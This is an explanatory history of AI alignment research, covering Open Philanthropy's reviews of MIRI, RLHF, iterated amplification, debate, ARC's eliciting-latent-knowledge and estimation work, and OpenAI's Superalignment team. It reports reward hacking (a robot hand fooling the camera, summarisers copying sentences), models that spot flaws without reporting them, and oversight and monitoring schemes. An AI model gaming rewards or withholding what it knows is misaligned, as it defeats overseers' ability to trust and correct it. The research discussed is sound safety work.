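Most reviewers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI, though some thought it could be beneficial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgement matters more than the comparison with a graduate student, because hiring stronger mathematicians could improve MIRI's results but would not make its theory apply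 to deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its staff wrote that they could have defended any figure between nothing and $1.5 million. They gave something partly because of MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, the chance that their own assessment was wrong, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Outside the mathematics, they thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that its staff had too little experience of machine learning. MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest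 grant so far.

### How much an unfavourable review can show

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. The first respects logical relations between statements and the second learns from patterns, but the simple ways of doing each turned out to be incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which he thought much more interesting. He also argued that a doubly exponential method was progress, because earlier ideal methods of induction could not be computed at all. MIRI also supplied the missing steps in the criticised proof.

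The academics had therefore judged two preliminary papers without seeing the result that made them worthwhile. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought submitting them was a surprising mistake by MIRI, since donors already doubted the technical quality of its work and the reviewers would obviously assess that quality.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, and that this was likely whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time when there has been real progress and 95% of the time when there has not. Someone who starts with even odds and hears an unfavourable opinion should lower the probability of progress to

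0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 46%

A favourable opinion would raise the probability to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. These figures are only an illustration, and the real reviewers may have been more discerning. Their descriptions of the papers were mostly accurate, and they praised the work on HOL.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation gave considerable weight to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. The foundation had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so it worried less that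 a large one would look like a special endorsement.

This was still one reviewer's opinion. If each qualified reviewer had a 5% chance of being impressed by work without real value, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten reviewers would be impressed. The foundation remained sceptical of the research after weighing its advisers' opinions and arguments, and had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The sevenfold increase in the total therefore does not mean that the foundation had come to think the work was likely to be useful.

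### Dewey's argument

Earlier in 2017 Dewey had published his own assessment of the part of the agenda that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This covered the work on logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors, but not the work on corrigibility or on specifying values. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear statement of why it considered the work so important, so he reconstructed the case himself:

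1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So people need such a description before they build the AI.

Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted whether MIRI's kind of description would help.

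He thought there was about a 25% chance that the work would apply to advanced AI. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he had heard only that two accomplished researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. If a neural network predicts its next input, someone could in theory describe it as an approximation to an ideal reasoner, but this might reveal nothing about how the network works or how it could fail. A practical approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

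Dewey's second piece of evidence was the work's lack of strong supporters among AI researchers. Poor communication could explain some of this, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But AI researchers had taken up other subjects that MIRI had promoted. Researchers at CHAI were publishing on corrigibility and value specification, and Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. After taking the lack of supporters into account, Dewey thought that if people did little other alignment research, there was a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help.

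He knew of one good reason to distrust this kind of evidence. A very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated MIRI's decision theory had persuaded him that it was a significant advance, yet few others in their profession supported it. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for that. He did not apply the same explanation to the rest of the work because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who vouched for it.

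He was about 75% confident that training AI to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of was more promising than MIRI's theory. If this training worked, the theory would have little to add, so he lowered his probability that it would matter to about 10%. Treating his figures as independent would give 5%, a 20% chance that the theory could help multiplied by a 25% chance that it would still be needed. He therefore seems to have thought that in cases where the theory could help, there was about an even chance that people would still need it. He also said that the confidence of MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful, raised the lowest probability he was willing to assign.

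Work with a 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is still worth funding, and few others would fund it. Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue that researchers would notice if it was more important than it seemed, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. The discussion in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work* includes a similar argument, that a portfolio of research should cover assumptions nobody else is exploring.

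### The replies

Soares wanted to change Dewey's third step. He meant that some decisions that look small early in a design make the finished system extremely hard to align, not that every minor bug would be fatal. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought a careful team was most likely to fail because its AI did not work, or because the team could see that the AI was misaligned but did not know how to fix it.

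He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether basic theory helps, because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. Better examples were Bayesian probability and the work of Shannon and Turing. But people remember these precedents because they succeeded, so an estimate of MIRI's chances would also need to count the mathematical theories that seemed equally fundamental and led nowhere.

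In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares agreed with the advisers that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default its builders would probably lack a principled understanding of how it reasoned. But he was much more pessimistic than they were about aligning such a system without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. More or better theorems about ideal agents would not have settled either disagreement.

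Some readers suspected bias in the comparison with other approaches. One argued that learning from humans might look more promising only because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. Christiano, whose proposals Dewey had in mind, accepted the general point but replied that his ideas were already concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise. He also expected many of their problems to come up in MIRI's approach. The reader who had suggested this bias also noted that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Someone else answered that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out working on it.

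Yudkowsky's best-known reply to such doubts is a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). It is set in a world where people have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error, without Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, a mathematician, wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso cannot see what this has to do with reaching the Moon, since nobody plans to travel by cannonball. Beth answers that people who cannot calculate a cannonball's path, even in an idealised case, do not understand motion well enough to aim a rocket. The cannonball stands for tiling agents, and the missing calculus stands for theories such as logical uncertainty.

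MIRI had used the comparison before, in the 2015 essay *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*. In the essay, an imagined sceptic asks what would go wrong without calculus, and whether the pilot would be unable to add up tiny vectors in time to correct the course. The essay's answer, much like the one Demski and Garrabrant later gave, is that the research is meant to fill a gap in understanding rather than prevent one particular accident.

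The analogy explains why someone might study a machine that nobody will build. It gives little reason to believe that MIRI had chosen the right machine. Readers already know that cannonballs and rockets obey the same laws, but Dewey doubted that ideal reasoners and neural networks have enough in common. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that rocket engineers could learn from failed launches. MIRI expected a failure with superintelligence to be final, but the dialogue doesn't include this premise, and it would not rule out learning from weaker systems first.

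### What would count as success or failure

In a note written before the 2016 review and included in Soares's comments, Yudkowsky said that progress would mainly look like conceptual clarity. He expected methods that could work in a safe AI to have a simple core, explainable in about three paragraphs, that would make a reviewer think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a difficult proof was more likely to mean that MIRI was still confused. By this standard, the paper on HOL was a weaker sign of progress than the reviewers thought, and their low opinion of the other papers did not indicate failure. Logical induction partly fits his description, since its proofs are long but the idea of a market that no efficient trader can exploit can be explained briefly.

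This is a reasonable account of some good theory, but it is hard to use as a test, because an idea that looks obvious may or may not be the simple core of a solution. Yudkowsky's own example was Armstrong's utility indifference, which he said had "completely failed to work" but was still progress, because anyone who knew about it would not repeat the mistake. If failed solutions count as progress, someone has to specify what would count against the programme. Soares suggested a better test when he wrote that outsiders could judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions more objectively once it had a record of solving its problems or failing to.

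*Plausible cases for HRAD work and locating the crux in the "realism about rationality" debate*, a LessWrong post, separates two cases for the research that call for different evidence. The first is that the work clears up confusion, which helps builders predict, detect and fix safety problems. One could test this by asking builders which mistakes they had avoided because of the work. The second is that the work yields a precise theory from which people can build an agent they understand, and testing this would require a working design.

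Neither kind of evidence had appeared by 2026. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and their developers have not reported using logical induction or functional decision theory to design them or check their safety. So far, the advisers' forecast about deep learning looks sound. This does not mean that the mathematics is wrong or that nobody will ever use it.

Academic uptake has been modest and mostly outside machine learning. Garrabrant and his co-authors presented logical induction at a 2017 conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer built on it in a theory of how agents with limited computing power should make decisions. The *Journal of Philosophy* published an article on functional decision theory in 2020. This is more uptake than the 2016 reviews would have suggested, although Demski had worked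 at MIRI and so was part of the original group.

The problems MIRI posed have spread further than its theorems. Soares presented his paper on value learning at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2016, and MIRI lists it as reprinted in a 2018 collection on AI safety. Thornley's theorems of 2024 start from the shutdown problem that Soares, Armstrong and their colleagues failed to solve. By Yudkowsky's standard this is a success, since later researchers began where the earlier attempt failed. But it also supports Dewey's distinction, because he had set corrigibility and value learning apart from the rest of MIRI's research, which was on highly reliable agent design.

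Funding is a poor substitute for these tests. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that without a stronger case for the research, they were unlikely to keep renewing their support in two or three years. Timelines Wiki lists further grants in 2019 and 2020, and the 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received from the foundation. But the staff had said from the beginning that they were also paying for benefits other than mathematical results, and by then MIRI was keeping much of its new work private, so outsiders could not review it as they had reviewed its earlier work in 2016.

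Nobody in these exchanges set a date by which the mathematics should have proved useful. Ten years is a short time in which to judge most branches of mathematics, but MIRI needed its theory before anyone built a superintelligence. A theory finished later would fail MIRI's original purpose, even if it were good mathematics.

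## Human feedback and its successors at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center

Daniel Dewey doubted MIRI's mathematical approach partly because he thought it was better to train AI to reason in ways that people approve of. Researchers pursuing this alternative expected the first very capable AI to be a larger version of the neural networks that engineers were already training. If they were right, people could experiment on existing systems to find out which alignment methods fail.

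Paul Christiano set out this bet in a 2016 essay on "prosaic AI alignment". He thought a large neural network could plausibly match fast human thinking. Engineers could then add memory and attention, and use reinforcement learning to train the whole system to think at a human level. He did not claim that existing training methods were safe. He expected them to fail at some point and wanted replacements that cost little more to use, because developers would otherwise ignore them. Ten years later, in *Returning to ARC*, he judged the essay a good description of AI in 2026.

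### Concrete problems

All four of the advisers who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016 also helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), along with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google. Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah were the lead authors. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they chose five, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

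| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Cover its camera so that it sees no dirt |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional change | Behave in a factory as it learned to behave in an office |

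MIRI's researchers had looked for questions they could not answer even with unlimited computing power. Amodei and his co-authors instead started from long-term dangers that already appeared on a small scale in existing systems, because other machine-learning researchers could connect these to their own work.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as harmful behaviour that the system's designer did not intend, and sorted accidents into five problems by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what these definitions leave out. For example, a harmful system may do exactly what its designer intended if the organisation that ordered it chose a bad objective. This is a fair criticism of the five problems as a guide to everything that can go wrong with AI, but they were only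 meant to cover accidents.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a month later. The agenda covered eight research areas and assumed that somebody already had extremely capable learning systems, similar in kind to existing ones, and wanted to use them safely. One area was "mild optimisation", or how to build an AI that stops once a result is good enough, unlike the AI in Bostrom's example that checks its 32 paperclips forever. Another was "conservative concepts", or how to get an AI that has seen many burritos to make an ordinary one and avoid strange objects that its classifier would also accept.

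MIRI made little progress on this agenda. Jessica Taylor, who led it, came to think this was mainly because the problems were too hard. She and her colleagues had chosen them because they seemed important and possibly solvable, without a strong idea of how to solve them. A mathematician could usually recognise a good answer to a problem in the older agenda, but nobody could even state some of the new problems mathematically. One of these was how to give an AI a goal about the world instead of about its own sensor readings. Taylor worked in detail on one problem, how a system can notice that its training data fit more than one concept, but later thought this work was probably a dead end. She spent much of her time on logical induction instead.

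Several of the people MIRI had counted on for the agenda then left. Senior staff had also become more worried about timelines, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), and MIRI put its new effort into a separate programme that it kept private. The outcome is poor evidence about whether people can study alignment on learning systems, because Taylor preferred theory to experiments and the group worked mostly on paper.

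### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for most tasks people care about, nobody can write a good one. To train a robot to scramble an egg, an engineer would need a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score, and the robot might score well without making anything edible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with people's choices between short video clips. With this method, a person can teach any task they can recognise, including one they could not demonstrate.

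The project was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Its system runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, or calls them equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

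Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts over the first and second clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the same idea as the rating system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, P₁ is about 73%. The reward model learns by minimising

loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

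over all the comparisons, where P₂ = 1 − P₁. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and if they called it a tie, both are ½. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss. Choosing the second adds 1.31, so the model changes its predictions much more when a choice surprises it.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any choice was random, which lowers the 73% to 71%. To save time, they also trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This made the results worse on some tasks.

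The people giving feedback were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for the simulated robots, or 35 to 58 minutes of work at that speed, and about 5,500 for the Atari video games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Many of the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score, and a few did better. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, although nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip.

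"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reported that people had to keep making comparisons while the agent learned. When the reward model was trained only on early behaviour, the agent could exploit the model's mistakes. In the table-tennis game Pong, one such agent learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so its rallies could go on indefinitely.

Researchers at OpenAI applied the method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models in 2019. By 2022 the company was using it to train models to follow instructions, and it also used RLHF to make ChatGPT. AI companies have used RLHF more than any other technique from the early agendas.

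### When people cannot judge the answer

A reward model trained on people's choices learns to favour what looks good to them. When OpenAI announced the 2017 results, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In the 2019 work on language models, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained models on 60,000 human comparisons of summaries, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. The raters liked these summaries, perhaps because they were checking for accuracy and a copied sentence is easy to check.

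Both problems were easy to notice, but a rater may be unable to tell what is wrong with a long computer program or a plan for a new drug. Training then rewards the system for flaws that raters miss as well as for real quality. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to deal with this, all using AI to help people judge AI.

Christiano proposed iterated amplification. A person takes a question too hard for them, splits it into easier questions and gives those to copies of an AI assistant. A new assistant then learns to give the resulting answer directly. The person uses copies of the new assistant for still harder questions, and the process repeats.

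Suppose a person wants to know where a card ends up after 64 repetitions of the same shuffle, but the assistant can follow only one. The person can follow two shuffles by asking the assistant twice. The next assistant learns to follow two shuffles in one step, so asking it twice covers four, and after six rounds the assistant can follow all 64. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five problems of roughly this kind in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They used simple programs in place of the person, so the experiment showed that the training could work but not that people could break real questions into parts.

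Yudkowsky made MIRI's main objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He doubted that training would produce a close enough imitation of a helpful person, because it selects for systems that behave well on the examples people check, and many different systems might do that. He also saw no reason to expect a large collection of slightly wrong imitations to be safe just because each one looked safe. If an answer is right only when 10,000 smaller answers are all right, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a right answer is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

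Christiano had already suggested giving each question to several copies and taking the majority answer. With three copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.0003%, and the chance that all 10,000 answers are right rises to 97%. This calculation assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but copies of the same network tend to make the same mistakes, and if the network had learned a bad goal, all the copies would have it.

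Christiano replied that the imitation did not have to be perfect. He thought each assistant only had to be trying to help and willing to accept correction, because it would then help people find and fix its remaining faults. Each round would also be overseen by a person working with many copies of the previous assistant, and together they should know more than the assistant they are training. They could look for situations in which it would misbehave and examine its internal workings. This answer is reasonable if they can find hidden faults this way, but in 2018 nobody knew how to do that reliably. Much of Christiano's later research has been about this problem.

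Yudkowsky also questioned whether people can split up every kind of thinking. Someone may need years of study to have a new idea in physics, and it is unclear whether thousands of assistants could have the same idea if each worked briefly on a small piece. Christiano thought the assistants might be able to carry out a long process of learning in small steps, but regarded this as an open question.

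### Debate and reward modelling

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a contest in which two copies of an AI give different answers to a question and take turns criticising each other, and a person decides who won. In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday, and the AIs suggest Alaska and Bali. One AI objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other answers that an express application takes two weeks. The person would not have thought of either point but can check both.

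The proposal assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. There is an argument from complexity theory that, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP by reading a single proof, but can settle any problem in the much larger class PSPACE by judging a debate. Irving and his co-authors tried a very small version, in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

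At DeepMind, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People first use comparisons to train AIs for simple jobs, such as checking the grammar or the plot of a story. They then use these helpers to judge the work of an AI that writes whole novels. The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where William Saunders and colleagues tested part of the idea in 2022. They trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Worryingly, even large models seemed able to detect some flaws that they did not put into words.

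Debate has been tested more than the other two. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem from trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater could know the argument was wrong but be unable to find the mistake. The judge then had no good reason to believe either debater.

Experiments with language models have produced mixed evidence on debate. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate always worked better than having one AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also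 worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but on other tasks it sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Hiding a text from the judge is a limited test, because a person judging a superintelligence would lack ability as well as information.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight fares as the gap in ability between overseer and AI grows, measuring the gap in chess-style rating points. At a gap of 400 points, roughly that between a strong club player and a grandmaster, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, even with the best use of intermediate overseers. This was the highest rate among the methods they studied. The rate was about 10% when the overseer had to find a deliberate weakness in a computer program.

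There has been more progress on the theory. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a new form of debate that deals with the hidden mistake. One AI divides its argument into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be right. They proved that the honest side can win without doing much more work than its opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in these estimates do not change the answer too much, and it is not yet clear how many real questions meet that condition.

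### DeepMind's move away from toy environments

Before it worked on reward modelling, DeepMind's safety team studied agents in simple simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, contained eight of them, each a small grid of squares. The agent could see its reward, but not a second score that measured whether it behaved as the researchers wanted. In a task that *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes, the agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly. The quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. Standard learning agents earned high rewards and low hidden scores on tasks like this, because their reward didn't depend on what happened to the box.

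The following year, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind sorted safety problems into three groups. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains them with a robot vacuum cleaner:

- Specification is about whether the goal is right. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again and again.
- Robustness is about unfamiliar conditions. If the vacuum cleaner has never met a vase, it may break one because it does not know that vases are fragile.
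- Assurance is about whether people can understand the machine and switch it off.

The gridworlds made these problems easy to reproduce, but a method that protects a box on a grid may have little to do with how a language model behaves. Once large language models existed, researchers could study deception and reward hacking directly in systems that people were using.

In DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and his co-authors assume that AI will continue to develop along current lines, without sudden large jumps, and that AI matching highly skilled people could plausibly exist by 2030. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, which they hope to do with "amplified oversight", their name for methods such as debate. The second is to limit what the model can access and use other systems to monitor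 it, as a company might with an employee who could be a spy, in case the training has failed. In 2018 DeepMind's researchers had mainly been looking for a way to give an AI the right goal, and by 2025 they also wanted protection in case they did not find one.

### What the AI knows but does not report

Saunders's result suggested that a model can detect a problem without reporting it. Before Saunders published it, Christiano had left OpenAI and made this possibility the subject of the first report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). ARC described the central difficulty as learning how to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

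The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. According to a reader's summary under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a "predictor" watches the vault through a camera, works out what each possible action would lead to, and produces a video of what the camera will show. People train another component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks normal, although the predictor may have worked out that the diamond is gone.

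People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two quite different reporters would pass:

| | Diamond present | Diamond visibly gone | Thief has fooled the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter that states what the predictor knows | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| Reporter that states what a person watching the video would believe | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first two columns, so ordinary training cannot distinguish them. If the training data also includes some cases from the third column that people have labelled wrongly, the second reporter fits the data better than the first.

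ARC's researchers treated this as a game in which one person proposed a training method and another tried to describe a situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong reporter. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC could describe such a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. These failures may never happen in practice, but ARC considered the worst case because it wanted a method that would still work for systems far more capable than any it could test. ARC also offered prizes for proposals from the public, and in 2022 it paid $250,000 for 32 prizewinning proposals and $24,000 for 24 honourable mentions.

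### Heuristic arguments

Christiano and his colleagues then tried to avoid needing a translation, using an approach ARC called "mechanistic anomaly detection". The predictor's video normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If people had that explanation, they could check whether it also applied in a new case. If it did not, something unusual must be happening, even if nobody knew what.

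A complete proof about a large neural network would be far too long to find, so the explanation would have to be weaker than a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied "heuristic arguments". Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming its parts are unrelated, then correct the estimate if they find a connection. For example, they can estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, though they cannot prove there are infinitely many.

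*Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal that ARC chose in 2025. A developer can estimate how often an AI will do something catastrophic by running it on many random inputs and counting, but this does not work well for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who understands the system well enough to see that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability this way takes about three million samples, whereas counting catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸.

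ARC expects that people can always do at least as well as sampling by using a network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. If someone runs a network on N random inputs, the expected squared error of the average is V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. Roughly, the principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimating method, and for every network of that type a short explanation, such that the method

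- takes no longer than about N runs of the network;
- has a squared error of at most V/N;
- works by deduction from the network's structure.

The last condition is still informal. Suppose a network takes *n* yes-or-no values as input and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. A deductive method with an initial estimate of 0 and no explanation for these results would give only 100/2ⁿ, because it is not allowed to treat the tested inputs as evidence about the rest. This caution is useful if the network might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

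Another problem was that the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC prevented this by requiring the same explanation to work for a randomly chosen question about the network. Even then, the principle implies only that an explanation exists. ARC hopes to find it by following the network's training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, using about as much computation as the training itself.

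By 2026 ARC had a method that beats sampling for one simple class of networks, wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the greatest improvement for rare events. Running a network 10,000 times gives only a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. With about the same amount of computing, ARC's method can sometimes estimate the probability of such an event to within 30%. But networks with random weights have not learned anything, so they have little structure to explain. ARC has also started a public contest to improve the method.

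In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a physicist who joined ARC in 2024, describes several gaps in its work. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. It has spent little time on inputs like those real users type. Nobody there can explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and it is mostly on hold. Winer thinks the most neglected question is what the AI should be aligned to. He prefers an AI that leaves hard questions to the user's future self, an idea related to coherent extrapolated volition but more modest. Such an AI would have to improve the world in the user's eventual judgement without influencing that judgement, and ARC has not worked out how to specify this.

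In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher doubts that a computer could find the explanations, because a search would have to decide which facts about a network deserve a general explanation and which it should just record. A defender of the agenda replies that one could have raised the same objection to neural networks. Nobody tells a network when to memorise separate facts, such as that apples fall and pears fall, and when to learn a general rule, yet training often gets this right. The comparison gives some reason for hope, but finding an explanation of a network may be much harder than training it.

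Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after leading AI safety work at the US government's AI agency. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks it less than 50% likely that people can find them efficiently. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

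These claims are modest, and *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the work as a "theoretical backup plan". ARC is still very small, with eight employees according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian report based on a *New York Times* article. Christiano has also moved somewhat towards MIRI's old position, since he now believes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with new training methods. He still differs from MIRI in wanting to understand the networks people actually build.

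### Automating the research

To prepare for systems that people cannot supervise, OpenAI instead set out to automate alignment research. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

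The team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by Collin Burns and colleagues, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. There was no superhuman AI to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

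(result − weak model's score) / (large model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the large model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training also encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers. In predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, ordinary training almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap.

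The result is encouraging because it shows that a strong model does not have to copy all its supervisor's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues recognised that the large model had already been trained on much human writing about similar tasks, so the experiment may only have brought out abilities it already had. A superhuman AI may have no such examples for tasks beyond human ability. Human mistakes might also be easier for it to predict than the small network's mistakes were for the large model. In that case it could learn to say what people would believe, like the second reporter in ARC's example.

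The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received the promised 20%. The team therefore ended because of a conflict inside the company, when its technical plan had barely been tried. Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment work but left in August 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI created a smaller team, Mission Alignment, to promote the company's mission, and disbanded it in early 2026.

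Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, and the plan continued there. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem themselves, proposing ideas, running experiments and trying again. Anthropic reports that they did better than human researchers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety failures in language models, such as a tendency to flatter the user, with little human help.

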